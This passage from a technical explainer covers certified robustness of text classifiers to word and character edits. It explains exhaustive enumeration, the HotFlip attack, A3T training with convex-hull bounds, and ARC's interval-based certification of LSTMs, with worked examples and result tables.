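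For a text of 300 characters, four character deletions and one substitution produce 20,252,321,116 texts. The total budget is five, one less than in the word-level example, but the space is about 300,000 times as large. (If every character could be deleted or replaced by one neighbour, the formula would give nearly 100 billion, so perhaps many characters in that text were not editable.)

Without budgets, there are too many permitted texts to check one by one. Jia and colleagues calculated that when every word of an IMDB review can change at once, the median review has 10³¹ permitted versions and the largest has 10²⁷¹. At a billion texts per second, checking every version of the median review would take over 300 trillion years. Researchers still use this budget-free definition for synonym swaps. *S-GBT* (2026), for example, lets each word independently change to one of its nearest neighbours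 in the embedding space.

### Checking every text

Running the classifier on every permitted text gives an exact certificate if every prediction is correct. The search can stop at the first wrong prediction, but certifying an input requires checking every text.

This worked for Huang and colleagues on keyboard typos up to a budget of three for SST and two for AG News. One more typo would have increased the largest set of permitted texts from 1.4 million to 73 million for SST, and from 260,000 to 62 million for AG News. Synonym swaps remained feasible up to a budget of five because they permit fewer texts.

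Zhang and colleagues had to restrict their experiments for the same reason. For character edits on AG News, they allowed changes only in the first 30 or 35 characters of an article, and for character edits on SST2, they set every budget to one. Even within a 30-character prefix, four deletions and two substitutions gave 7,499,469 texts, which they considered too many to enumerate. In the ARC paper, they computed exhaustive accuracy for duplications and synonym swaps only up to a budget of three each. With a budget of five each, the test example with the most permitted texts has about 10¹⁰ of them.

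The limit has moved little since then. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) allowed edits that insert, delete or replace any character in a classifier's input. (The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of such edits that turns one into the other.) Any character can replace any other, so $m$ is much larger than for keyboard typos, and a single edit already gives up to 85,686 versions of an AG News article. On a modern graphics processor, checking them took 15 to 29 seconds per article on average, depending on the network. The much longer articles in a fake-news dataset took 16 to 20 minutes each, so they tested only 50 of them. With two edits, enumeration ran out of time on all four datasets.

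At 85,686 texts every 15 seconds, it would take about six weeks to get through the 20 billion versions of a single input, the 300-character text.

Training is even harder because the network changes after every step, so earlier checks no longer apply. If each training example in SST2 had as many versions as the 20-word sentence with budgets of two, one pass over the training set would require about 140 million runs of the network, and training needs many passes.

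A certificate may still be possible when there are too many permitted texts to enumerate. Interval bounds cover the 10³¹ versions of an IMDB review without checking each one, and the computation ARC needs grows only linearly with the length of the text when the budgets are fixed.

### How HotFlip searches

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) ranks all single replacements at once. It represents each position of the text as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which character or word stands there, so replacing one symbol with another moves the 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to these lists estimates how much each replacement would raise the loss.

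For a network that starts with word embeddings, the estimate takes a simple form. Let $e_w$ be the embedding of the current word $w$ at position $i$, let $e_v$ be that of a possible replacement $v$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at that position. The estimated change in the loss is

$$g_i \cdot (e_v - e_w).$$

One forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which computes gradients, give $g_i$ for every position. Scoring a replacement then takes only a subtraction and a dot product, without running the network again.

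HotFlip uses a beam search to find several edits that work well together. It keeps the $b$ most promising edited texts, computes fresh gradients for each, scores the possible next edits, and keeps the best $b$ again. A sequence's score is the sum of the estimates for its edits. Finding $r$ edits takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. With a beam of 10 and four edits, that is about 40 of each, while the 20-word sentence with budgets of four has 62,918 versions.

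Ebrahimi and colleagues treat inserting a character as a series of replacements, since every later character in the word moves one place to the right, and they add up the estimates for all of them. They treat deletion the same way, with the later characters moving one place to the left.

### What a failed attack leaves open

The gradient describes the loss only near the original text, and replacing a word can change its embedding a lot. Suppose each embedding is a single number $e$ and the loss is $L(e) = 10e^2 - e - 1$, where a negative loss again means a correct answer. The original word lies at 0, where the loss is −1 and the gradient is −1. The two permitted replacements lie at −0.1 and 0.5. HotFlip estimates that the first raises the loss by 0.1 and the second lowers it by 0.5, so it tries the first. The loss there is −0.8, and the classifier is still correct. At 0.5, however, the loss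 is 2.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and the classifier is wrong. A wider beam would have found this error, but no beam much smaller than the perturbation space can find every such error.

In practice, an attack can miss a change as simple as one synonym swap. Huang and colleagues found a favourable review of a "romp that hollywood too rarely provides" which a classifier labelled correctly under HotFlip's edits. Replacing "provides" with "gives" turned the label negative.

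Zhang and colleagues measured how often an attack misses a sentence that can be broken. They trained a word-level convolutional network on SST2 in the ordinary way and allowed up to two duplications and two synonym swaps. Its accuracy was 82.4% on the unedited test sentences, 55.8% under the HotFlip attack, and 47.9% when they checked every permitted text. HotFlip therefore found a misclassified edit for only about three quarters of the correctly classified sentences that had one. The sentences it missed, roughly 144 of the 1,821 in the test set (7.9 points), would look robust to someone who ran only the attack.

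When Zhang and colleagues also allowed two stop-word deletions, HotFlip accuracy barely changed, at 54.8%, but exhaustive accuracy fell to 42.4%, widening the gap to 12.4 points. In this experiment, the larger space contained many more harmful texts, and HotFlip missed most of the additional ones.

A stronger attack can narrow the gap considerably. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer, a newer character-level attack, with enumeration for a single edit. The two accuracies differed by less than 0.2 percentage points across all their datasets and types of network. On AG News, one type of network scored 62.20% under Charmer and 62.07% under enumeration. The researchers could measure this difference only because they had enumerated the space. With two edits, accuracy under Charmer fell to 46.47%, and there was no exhaustive figure to compare it with.

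## A3T: over-approximating some edits and searching the rest

A search such as HotFlip can handle any kind of edit, including deletions and duplications, but it may miss the most damaging text. Interval bounds cover every permitted text, but in 2019 they worked only for substitutions. A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training) combines the two. Zhang and colleagues divide the specification into two parts, search through the edits in one and over-approximate the edits in the other. This training method produces more robust classifiers but no proofs about them.

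### The algorithm

For a training text $x$ with label $y$ and a specification $S$, A3T estimates the worst-case loss as follows:

1. Split $S$ into $S_{\text{aug}}$, the transformations to search, and $S_{\text{abs}}$, the transformations to over-approximate. (The names come from "augmentation" and "abstraction".)
2. Search $S_{\text{aug}}(x)$ for the $k$ texts with the highest loss.
3. Around each of these texts $z$, build a region that contains every text $S_{\text{abs}}$ can produce from $z$, and compute an upper bound $u(z)$ on the loss in that region.
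4. Return the largest of the $k$ bounds.

Training then minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this estimate,

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(x,y) + \kappa \max_{z \,\in\, \text{top}_k(S_{\text{aug}},\,x)} u(z),$$

where $\kappa$ rises steadily, so that the network first learns the task and then becomes robust. In the experiments $k$ was 2.

Suppose the text is "the movie is good" and the user permits one stop-word deletion and one synonym swap, either "movie" to "film" or "good" to "great". The search part contains two texts, the original and "movie is good", and A3T keeps both. The region around the original also covers "the film is good" and "the movie is great", and the region around the shorter text also covers "film is good" and "movie is great". Two bounds therefore cover all six permitted texts. A longer text usually has more than $k$ ways to delete words, and A3T keeps only the $k$ that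 look worst.

Since step 3 starts from $z$ rather than $x$, a region can include some chained edits. If the search duplicates "movie", the region may contain a text in which one copy has become "film", which the specification language forbids. This makes training slightly stricter than necessary.

A3T is the same as training with interval bounds alone if every transformation goes into $S_{\text{abs}}$, and the same as ordinary adversarial training if none does. The second case occurs when the user permits only stop-word deletions and duplications, and Zhang and colleagues left that specification out when they later compared A3T with ARC.

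### A region that covers combinations of edits

A plain box is a poor fit for a small budget, because a box around all texts with up to two substitutions also contains the text in which every word has changed. For this reason, Huang and colleagues had already replaced the box with a convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of some chosen points. A3T extends their construction to several transformations at once and to edits that span more than one word, such as adjacent swaps.

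A text of $N$ words with $d$ numbers per embedding is a point in a space of $N \times d$ dimensions. Write $x$ for that point as well as for the text. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be all the texts that a single edit from $S_{\text{abs}}$ can produce, and let $B = \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_n$ be the sum of the budgets in $S_{\text{abs}}$. Each single edit gives one vertex,

$$v_i = x + B\,(x_i - x),$$

which lies in the same direction from $x$ as $x_i$ does, but $B$ times as far away. The region is the convex hull of $x$ and all the $v_i$.

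Suppose a text has two words, each embedded as the single number 0, and replacing either word changes its number to 1. The single edits lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so with a budget of two edits, the hull is the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The text with both words replaced lies at (1, 1), halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the triangle contains it even though only the single edits were listed.

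No text lies at (2, 0), but the hull includes such points so that the method never has to list combinations of edits. The hull has one vertex for the original text and one for each single edit, so the AG News article with 721 possible typos gives 722 vertices, whatever the budget.

### Why the hull contains every permitted text

Write $\Delta_i = x_i - x$ for the displacement that a single edit causes. For a substitution or a swap, $\Delta_i$ is zero everywhere except at the words that the edit changes. Now take any permitted text $y$ that results from $q$ edits, numbered 1 to $q$ for convenience. The edits do not overlap, so each one changes different coordinates. They also apply in parallel to the original text, so each has the same effect as it would alone. Their displacements therefore add up:

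$$y = x + \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_q.$$

Since $v_i = x + B\Delta_i$, we can rewrite this as

$$y = \Big(1 - \frac{q}{B}\Big)\,x + \frac{1}{B}\,(v_1 + \dots + v_q).$$

The budgets guarantee that $q \le B$, so none of the weights is negative, and they sum to 1. Therefore $y$ is a weighted average of $x$ and the vertices, so it lies in the hull.

The argument fails for deletion at the step that adds up displacements, because deleting a word shifts every later word. Suppose a four-word text has the embeddings (1, 2, 3, 4), its first two words are stop words, and zeros fill any empty places at the end.

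| Edit | Resulting point | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the first word | (2, 3, 4, 0) | (1, 1, 1, −4) |
| Delete the second word | (1, 3, 4, 0) | (0, 1, 1, −4) |
| Delete both | (3, 4, 0, 0) | (2, 2, −3, −4) |

The first two displacements sum to (1, 2, 2, −8), which is very different from the third displacement. With a budget of two, the vertices are (3, 4, 5, −4) and (1, 4, 5, −4). The third coordinate is 3 in the original and 5 in both vertices, so it lies between 3 and 5 everywhere in the hull, but it is 0 in the text with both words deleted. The hull therefore excludes a permitted text, so a bound computed from it could be wrong rather than merely loose.

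Deletions also interfere with substitutions, because a displacement computed for the third word no longer applies once that word becomes the second. Duplications cause the same problem by moving words later. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every specification, but their proof sets each displacement to zero outside the matched words, which is correct only for transformations that preserve length. In their experiments, they over-approximated only such transformations.

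### From the hull to intervals

The computation needed to propagate a convex hull through a whole network can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A3T therefore converts the hull to intervals right after the first layer, which has to be affine, meaning that each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. An affine function's value at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points, so it can't exceed the largest value at a vertex or fall below the smallest. A3T runs the first layer on $x$ and on every $v_i$, and takes the minimum and maximum for each neuron. A convolution is affine, and a ReLU can follow it because ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so the minimum and maximum still occur at vertices. From the second layer on, A3T uses ordinary interval bound propagation.

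The vertices are not enough to bound the first layer's output if that layer multiplies its inputs. On the triangle above, the product of the two coordinates is 0 at all three corners, which would give the interval [0, 0], but the product is 1 at (1, 1), which is a permitted text. An LSTM multiplies gates by states at every step, so A3T can't be used with it. One could still give an LSTM a separate box for each word, as Jia and colleagues did, but those boxes don't account for the budget.

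How much the hull helps depends on how evenly the edits contribute. Suppose a neuron's input includes ten replaceable words, replacing any one of them adds 1 to the neuron's value, and the budget is two replacements. Every vertex of the hull adds 2 × 1 = 2, so the hull's upper bound on the increase is 2, which is exact. A plain box allows all ten words to change at once, so its bound is 10.

Now suppose there are only two replaceable words, whose replacements add 3 and 1. The true maximum is 4, which the box gives exactly. The hull gives 2 × 3 = 6 because it counts the most harmful edit twice. Neither region is always better, but both bounds are valid, so a method could compute both and keep the smaller one.

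The hull gets looser with several transformations because only the sum of their budgets enters the formula. Suppose the character string is "cc" and two transformations, each with a budget of one, turn "c" into "b" and "c" into "d" respectively. The hull correctly contains "bd" and "db", but it also contains "bb", which would require using the first transformation twice. The overestimate can be large. If one transformation has a budget of one and adds 5, and another has a budget of three and adds 1 each time, the true maximum is 5 + 3 = 8, but the hull gives 4 × 5 = 20.

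The analysis loses more precision after the first layer. In the word-level network for SST2, each first-layer neuron takes a window of five words as input, and its interval covers the worst edits within that window. At the next layer, the analysis treats these intervals as independent, so it allows for the worst edits in every window at once, even if together they far exceed the edit budget.

### What the experiments compared

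Zhang and colleagues trained a character-level convolutional network on AG News articles, and a word-level and a character-level one on SST2 sentences. Each specification combined a substitution, which A3T over-approximated, with one or two other edits, which it searched. For characters, the substitution was a keyboard typo, and the other edit was swapping two adjacent characters, deleting a character or inserting a keyboard neighbour. For words, the substitution was a synonym swap, and the other edits were stop-word deletion and duplication.

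Every transformation had a budget of two, except in the character-level experiments on SST2, where it was one. On AG News, the edits could change only the start of each article. These limits made it possible to use exhaustive accuracy in the comparison.

The experiments compared five training methods. Normal training used only the original texts. Random augmentation added a randomly edited text for each example, and HotFlip augmentation added texts found by the attack. A3T (HotFlip) used the attack to search $S_{\text{aug}}(x)$, while A3T (search) checked every text in it, which was feasible because $S_{\text{aug}}(x)$ is much smaller than $S(x)$. The 20-word sentence from the previous section has 2,072 permitted versions with two deletions and two synonym swaps, but only 37 with the deletions alone.

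The table gives exhaustive accuracy in per cent, as reported in Zhang's thesis.

| Network | Edits | Normal | Random | HotFlip | A3T (HotFlip) | A3T (search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, characters | swap, typo | 60.1 | 68.2 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| AG News, characters | delete, typo | 62.5 | 69.4 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| AG News, characters | insert, typo | 59.0 | 69.7 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
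| SST2, words | delete, synonym | 64.4 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| SST2, words | duplicate, synonym | 47.9 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 62.7 |
| SST2, words | delete, duplicate, synonym | 42.4 | 46.2 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 59.8 |
| SST2, characters | swap, typo | 23.0 | 28.2 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 48.7 |
| SST2, characters | delete, typo | 25.8 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 | 44.8 |
| SST2, characters | insert, typo | 24.4 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 44.7 | 55.2 |

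A3T (search) comes first in every row. On average it is 21.4 points above normal training, 15.7 above random augmentation and 7.8 above HotFlip augmentation. (The thesis gives 20.3, 14.6 and 6.7. It prints the gain over normal training for swaps and typos on SST2 as 15.7 points, although 48.7 − 23.0 is 25.7, and the same ten-point slip accounts for all three averages.)

### Accuracy on edited and unedited text

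The specification with three word-level transformations is the hardest of the word-level ones, and it shows both the benefit and the cost of A3T:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | HotFlip accuracy (%) | Exhaustive accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.4 | 54.8 | 42.4 |
| Random | 81.0 | 56.1 | 46.2 |
| HotFlip | 81.2 | 69.0 | 51.0 |
| A3T (HotFlip) | 78.8 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| A3T (search) | 77.7 | 69.8 | 59.8 |

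A model trained with A3T (search) misclassifies about 86 more of the 1,821 unedited test sentences than a normally trained model, but it classifies about 317 more sentences correctly under every permitted edit.

A network trained against one attack tends to score well when tested with the same attack, so HotFlip accuracy can be misleading when comparing HotFlip training with A3T (search). The two methods have similar HotFlip accuracies, 69.0% and 69.8%, but their exhaustive accuracies differ by 8.8 points. For swaps and typos on SST2, the two measures rank the networks differently. The HotFlip-trained network has the higher HotFlip accuracy, 63.9% against 57.1% for A3T (search), but the lower exhaustive accuracy, 34.8% against 48.7%.

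Robustness was quite different on the two datasets. On AG News, the model trained with A3T (search) was almost fully robust to the edits. For swaps and typos, its ordinary accuracy was 86.9% and its exhaustive accuracy was 86.8%. On all three specifications, its ordinary accuracy was at most 0.6 points below that of normal training. But the edits could reach only the start of an article, and the network read up to 300 characters, so it could probably identify the topic from the unchanged text.

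The character-level networks on SST2 are at the other extreme. A classifier that always answers "positive" would have an exhaustive accuracy of about 50%, since the two labels are about equally common in SST2 and no edit could change its answer. A3T (search) beats that on only one of the three specifications. Enumeration gives these figures exactly, so loose bounds at test time cannot explain them, and the networks are fragile even with one edit of each type.

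### How much of the gain comes from the over-approximation

A3T (HotFlip) and HotFlip augmentation use the same attack, so their results differ mostly because A3T over-approximates the substitutions. A3T (HotFlip) is 2.4 points better on average over the nine specifications, but 5.1 points worse for deletions and typos on SST2. Replacing HotFlip with the full search inside A3T adds another 5.4 points on average, and 12 on the character-level SST2 networks. More than two thirds of A3T's average advantage over HotFlip augmentation appears only when the full search is added.

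The over-approximation also contributes to that, because it removes the substitutions from the space that has to be searched. Without it, the search would have to cover every combination of deletions and synonyms for each training sentence. The evaluation has no baseline that does this, even for the smallest spaces. Such a baseline would show whether A3T's regions add anything to an exhaustive search or only reduce the computation it needs.

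Zhang and colleagues also tested training with over-approximation alone. Among their specifications, this was possible only for swaps and typos, since both preserve length. On AG News it gave an exhaustive accuracy of 86.9%, 0.1 points above A3T (search). On the character-level SST2 network it gave 47.0%, against 48.7% for A3T (search) and 35.2% for A3T (HotFlip), although the text of the thesis describes 47.0% as much lower than both versions of A3T.

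Ordinary accuracy on SST2 fell to 58.8%, from 77.0% with normal training and 70.2% with A3T (search). One likely reason is that the network's character embeddings are learned during training. Training can make typos harmless by moving the embeddings of keyboard neighbours closer together. But a swap can involve any two adjacent letters in a word, and its displacement is small only if those letters have similar embeddings. Shrinking the region for swaps therefore pushes many letters together, which makes words harder to distinguish. The pooled budget adds to the problem because the hull also allows for two swaps when the specification permits only one.

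In an earlier round of experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a separate set of word-level networks, trained for two edits of each type and tested with one to four. For A3T (search), exhaustive accuracy fell by 2.2 points as the deletion budget rose from one to four, by 1.9 to 2.5 points as the synonym budget did, and by 11.4 points as the duplication budget did. The other training methods lost at least 17.4 points on duplication. Robustness to two edits carried over to four for deletions and synonym swaps, which match only some words, but much less well for duplication, which matches all of them.

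### Choosing the split

Zhang and colleagues decided by hand which transformations to search and which to over-approximate, and they treat the choice as a setting to tune. Edits that change the length have to be searched, but length-preserving edits can be handled either way. The results for swaps suggest that the better choice depends on the data. On AG News the choice hardly mattered, while on SST2 over-approximating swaps lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 11 points compared with searching them. Zhang and colleagues left choosing the split automatically to future work in 2020, and Zhang still listed it as future work in 2024.

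The full search is also limited because it has to go through all of $S_{\text{aug}}(x)$ for every training example. When that set is large, Zhang and colleagues recommend using A3T (HotFlip) instead. In the experiments, this would have lost most of the improvement on the character-level SST2 networks. A better attack could replace HotFlip, and a tighter over-approximation could replace intervals, without changing the algorithm.

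### Why A3T gives no certificate

A3T's estimate of the worst-case loss may be too high or too low, because over-approximating the substitutions raises it and searching only some of the other edits lowers it.

Suppose A3T keeps two texts and finds bounds of −0.2 and −0.1, so its estimate is −0.1. If every permitted text has a loss below −0.5, the estimate is too high and the classifier is safer than it appears. But if one of the discarded deletions, combined with a synonym swap, produces a text with a loss of 0.3, the estimate is too low and the classifier fails. A3T returns −0.1 in both cases, so a negative estimate does not prove that the classifier is robust. The full search has the same problem because it ranks the texts before any synonyms change. It can drop a deletion from the top $k$ because it has little effect by itself, even if that deletion is the worst one once a synonym is swapped.

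Keeping every text in $S_{\text{aug}}(x)$ instead of the top $k$ could give a certificate. If the match functions depend only on the words they match, each permitted text lies in the region around one of the searched texts, so the classifier is robust if all the bounds are negative. For the 20-word sentence with two deletions and two synonym swaps, this would take 37 interval computations instead of 2,072 runs of the network.

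The saving shrinks as more of the edits change the length. If the user also permits two duplications, there are 6,555 ways to combine them with the deletions, and each combination needs its own region. Every further deletion or duplication multiplies the work, as it does in plain enumeration.

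## How ARC follows all permitted texts through a recurrent network

ARC, short for abstract recursive certification, certifies LSTMs without running the network separately for each combination of deletions and duplications. An LSTM processes text from left to right, so if two texts begin with the same words, it goes through the same states until the texts differ. For example, "to the movie" and "to the film" share the state after "to the", so the network has to compute that state only once.

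Zhang and colleagues develop ARC in two stages. The first reorganises enumeration so that a beginning shared by several texts is processed only once, and it gives exactly the same answer as checking every text. The second replaces sets of states with intervals, which makes the method fast but its answer approximate.

### Sharing the states of common beginnings

An LSTM's prediction depends only on its final state. To certify a text $x$, it is therefore enough to show that the last layer gives the correct label for every state in

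$$F = \{\text{LSTM}(z, h_0) : z \in S(x)\},$$

where $\text{LSTM}(z, h)$ is the state after the network starts from state $h$ and reads the words of $z$ one by one. If $z$ is empty, the state remains $h$. ("State" here covers both vectors that an LSTM passes from word to word, the hidden state and the cell state.)

Grouping the texts by their beginnings would be easy with a full list of texts, but making that list is exactly what takes too long. ARC instead describes each beginning by three quantities:

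- $i$, the number of words the network has read in the edited text;
- $j$, the number of words of the original text that those $i$ words account for;
- $S'$, the edits already spent, as a count for each transformation.

The set $H^{S'}_{i,j}$ contains every state that the network can be in after reading $i$ words that account for the first $j$ words of the input, using the transformations in $S'$. For example, if the input is "to the movie" and a rule can delete "to" or "the", one deletion reduces "to the" to either "the" or "to". The set $H^{\{\text{del}:1\}}_{1,2}$ therefore contains two states, one for each remaining word.

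The counts in $S'$ are exact, so a text with one deletion does not belong to the set for two deletions. Each count ranges from 0 to the budget of its transformation, which gives $\prod_k (\delta_k + 1)$ possible values of $S'$. If the budgets allow one deletion and one substitution, there are four values: no edits, a deletion, a substitution, or both.

ARC starts from $H^{\emptyset}_{0,0} = \{h_0\}$, before the network has read anything. It computes every other set from earlier ones, with two cases that depend on what happened to the last of the $j$ original words.

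If no edit touched that word, the network has just read $x_j$ itself. Before that, it had read one word fewer in both texts and had spent the same edits. This case contributes

$$\{\text{LSTM}(x_j, h) : h \in H^{S'}_{i-1,\,j-1}\}.$$

Otherwise, some transformation $T_k$ replaced the last $s_k$ original words with $t_k$ new ones. Before that, the network had read $t_k$ words fewer in the edited text, those words accounted for $s_k$ fewer original words, and $T_k$ had one use fewer. With $S'_{k\downarrow}$ for $S'$ after subtracting that use, and $u = x_{j-s_k+1} \dots x_j$ for the replaced words, each matching transformation contributes

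$$\{\text{LSTM}(z, h) : z \in f_k(u),\; h \in H^{S'_{k\downarrow}}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k}\}.$$

$H^{S'}_{i,j}$ is the union of these contributions. Each edit in the experiments consumes at least one original word, so every set depends only on sets with a smaller $j$, and ARC can compute the sets from left to right. For a text with $m$ words, $F$ is the union of $H^{S'}_{i,m}$ over all $i$ and all $S'$.

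### Why this equals full enumeration

Zhang and colleagues prove the equality by induction. In any edited version of the first $j$ words that uses exactly the edits in $S'$, the word $x_j$ belongs to at most one match, because matches can't overlap. If it belongs to none, removing it leaves an edited version of the first $j-1$ words. If it belongs to a match of $T_k$, removing the replacement leaves an edited version of the first $j - s_k$ words with one fewer use of $T_k$. Either way, the shorter text is already in an earlier set, so the recursion includes every edited version.

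It also adds no texts outside the permitted set. All matches refer to the original words, so an edit at the end of a text can't create or remove an earlier match. Any permitted ending can therefore follow any permitted beginning if the budgets allow it.

The recursion also works with rules that depend on the whole text, such as the part-of-speech check for synonyms, because one can work out in advance where in $x$ each rule applies.

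### "To the movie", state by state

Suppose the user permits one deletion of "to" or "the" and one substitution of "film" or "movies" for "movie". There are three ways to treat "to the" (keep both words or delete either one) and three choices for the last word, so there are nine permitted texts.

A toy network makes the states easy to follow. Its state is a single number that starts at 0, and it updates by

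$$h' = 0.5\,h + x,$$

where the embeddings $x$ are 0.2 for "to", 0.1 for "the", 1.0 for "movie", 1.2 for "film" and 0.9 for "movies". The table lists every non-empty set.

| $i$ | $j$ | Edits spent | Words read | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | nothing | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | none | to | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | deletion | nothing | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | none | to the | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | deletion | the; to | 0.1; 0.2 |
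| 3 | 3 | none | to the movie | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | deletion | the movie; to movie | 1.05; 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | substitution | to the film; to the movies | 1.3; 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | both | the film; to film; the movies; to movies | 1.25; 1.3; 0.95; 1.0 |

The fifth row uses both cases of the recursion. State 0.1 comes from the first case, where "to" is already gone and the network reads "the" from state 0. State 0.2 comes from the second case, where the rule deletes "the". The replacement is empty, so the network reads nothing and stays in the state it reached after reading "to".

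The last four rows contain the final states of all nine texts, which range from 0.95 for "the movies" to 1.3 for "to the film" and "to film". If the last layer labels a text positive whenever its final state exceeds 0.9, all nine texts are labeled positive. With a threshold of 1.0, "the movies" would get the wrong label, and no method could certify the classifier, however tight its bounds.

Running the network separately on the nine texts takes 21 steps, one for each word. The recursion takes 12, because it computes the states after "to", "the" and "to the" only once.

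### One interval for each set

Even with sharing, the final sets contain a state for every permitted text, so the 20-word sentence with two deletions and two synonym swaps ends with 2,072 states. In the second stage, ARC therefore keeps only one box for each set, with a lower and an upper bound for every coordinate of the state.

Write $\alpha(A)$ for the smallest box that contains a set $A$, $\sqcup$ for the join of two boxes and $\widehat{\text{LSTM}}$ for an LSTM step in interval arithmetic. The recursion becomes

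$$\hat H^{S'}_{i,j} = \widehat{\text{LSTM}}\big(\alpha(\{x_j\}),\, \hat H^{S'}_{i-1,\,j-1}\big) \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{k} \widehat{\text{LSTM}}\big(\alpha(f_k(u)),\, \hat H^{S'_{k\downarrow}}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k}\big),$$

where $k$ again runs over the transformations that match, and $u$ again stands for the words that $T_k$ replaces. The structure is the same as before, with boxes in place of sets and joins in place of unions. A set that was empty has to stay empty here. Filling it with zeros, for instance, would pull unrelated states into the next join.

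In the toy example, the two states after one deletion become the interval [0.1, 0.2], and the words "film" and "movies" become [0.9, 1.2]. The four final sets become

- no edits: [1.10, 1.10];
- a deletion: 0.5 × [0.1, 0.2] + 1.0 = [1.05, 1.10];
- a substitution: 0.5 × 0.2 + [0.9, 1.2] = [1.00, 1.30];
- both: 0.5 × [0.1, 0.2] + [0.9, 1.2] = [0.95, 1.30].

Their join is [0.95, 1.30], and each endpoint is a state that some permitted text produces. This computation takes seven interval steps. An interval step takes about as much computation as two ordinary steps, so the method saves nothing on such a short text. It saves computation with longer texts and larger budgets, because processing a set takes the same amount of work however many states its box covers.

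The proof of soundness is by induction on the recursion. The first box contains the initial state. If all earlier boxes contain the sets they stand for, the next box does too, because the interval step returns a box that contains every state the network can reach from those boxes, and a join contains both of its input boxes. The final join therefore contains all of $F$. If interval arithmetic on the last layer then shows that the worst-case loss is negative for the whole box, the classifier is correct on every permitted text.

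ARC also keeps the edit counts separate, so it doesn't have to pool the budgets, whereas A3T does. In the earlier example with budgets of one and three, A3T's convex hull gave a bound of 20, although the true maximum was 8. For a recurrent network that only adds up its inputs, ARC gives exactly 8, because no path through the recursion exceeds either budget.

### Where the precision goes

Interval arithmetic works unusually well on the toy network because every quantity enters the calculation only once. In a real LSTM, however, the gates and the new content all depend on the same word and the same previous state. ARC takes its rules for this step from Jia and colleagues.

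Suppose one coordinate of the cell state lies in [1, 2]. The network multiplies it by a forget gate, which controls how much old content the network keeps. If the gate lies in [0.5, 0.8], the product lies in [0.5, 1.6]. The network then adds new content times an input gate. If the new content lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and the input gate in [0.2, 0.4], their product lies in [−0.2, 0.2], and the updated cell state lies in [0.3, 1.8]. The cell state reaches 1.8 only if the old state, both gates and the new content all take their largest values at once, and perhaps no permitted text makes that happen. The next step starts from this wider interval.

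Joins lose precision in a different way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two groups of texts whose states lie in [1, 2] and [10, 12]. The join is [1, 12], which also includes the values between 2 and 10, even though no text produces them.

A gap like this is harmless if the output of the rest of the network only increases or only decreases with the state, since the extreme values still occur at end points of the original intervals. It matters when the output increases over some states and decreases over others. For example, the function $(h-6)^2$ is at least 16 on both original intervals, but it falls to 0 at $h = 6$, in the middle of the gap.

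With several coordinates, a join can loosen the bounds even if the network only adds. Suppose one group of texts has its first coordinate in [1, 2] and its second in [10, 12], and another group has these ranges swapped. The sum of the coordinates lies between 11 and 14 for both groups. After the join, each coordinate lies in [1, 12], so the bounds on the sum are 2 and 24. If the correct label requires a sum above 5, the classifier is correct on all of these texts, but ARC can't certify that from the joined box.

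In principle, one could avoid the last join by running the last layer on each final box separately and taking the worst bound, which would still be sound and at least as tight. The joins inside the recursion are harder to avoid because they keep the number of boxes small. Zhang and colleagues note that ARC would also work with shapes other than boxes, such as zonotopes, which can represent how one coordinate rises when another falls.

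Rules that replace several words at once also make the approximation looser. For example, if a rule replaces "a funny" with either "an amusing" or "a comic", ARC draws one box around "an" and "a" and another around "amusing" and "comic", so the computation also covers "an comic" and "a amusing". Processing each replacement separately and joining the results would prevent this but take more steps.

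This mixing has little effect on the first two rules in the film-review specification. For example, the phrases "this is", "this 's", "it is" and "it 's" already include every combination of their first and second words, so the only phrase the boxes can add back is the original.

### Why the work grows in proportion to the text

With separate values for $i$ and $j$, the number of sets seems to grow with the square of the text's length. Most of the sets are empty, however. Because match and output lengths are fixed, an edited text that accounts for $j$ original words and has used the edits in $S'$ must have exactly

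$$i = j + \sum_k (t_k - s_k)\,\delta'_k$$

words, where $\delta'_k$ is the number of uses of $T_k$. For each combination of $j$ and $S'$, at most one set is therefore non-empty.

In the earlier example of a 20-word sentence with two deletions and two synonym swaps, $S'$ has 9 possible values, and $i$ and $j$ each run from 0 to 20. That makes 21 × 21 × 9 = 3,969 sets, of which at most 21 × 9 = 189 are non-empty. For a 40-word sentence, the total nearly quadruples to 15,129, but the maximum number of non-empty sets only about doubles, to 369. With fixed budgets, ARC's work therefore grows linearly with the length of the text.

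For a plain LSTM, $i$ is redundant because $j$ and $S'$ determine it. It becomes important in networks that use the states at every position.

### Reading from both ends

A bidirectional LSTM, or Bi-LSTM, consists of two LSTMs, one of which reads the text forwards and the other backwards. A later layer combines their results. To certify the backward half, ARC reverses the text and every transformation. With $u^R$ for the reversal of a word sequence $u$,

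$$\varphi^R(u) = \varphi(u^R), \qquad f^R(u) = \{z^R : z \in f(u^R)\}.$$

Reversing a rule that turns "a funny" into "an amusing" gives one that turns "funny a" into "amusing an". Synonym swaps, single-word deletions and duplications stay the same, but an insertion rule that returns $w\,v$ becomes one that returns $v\,w$. Applying the reversed rules to the reversed text produces exactly the permitted texts in reverse, so the same recursion works.

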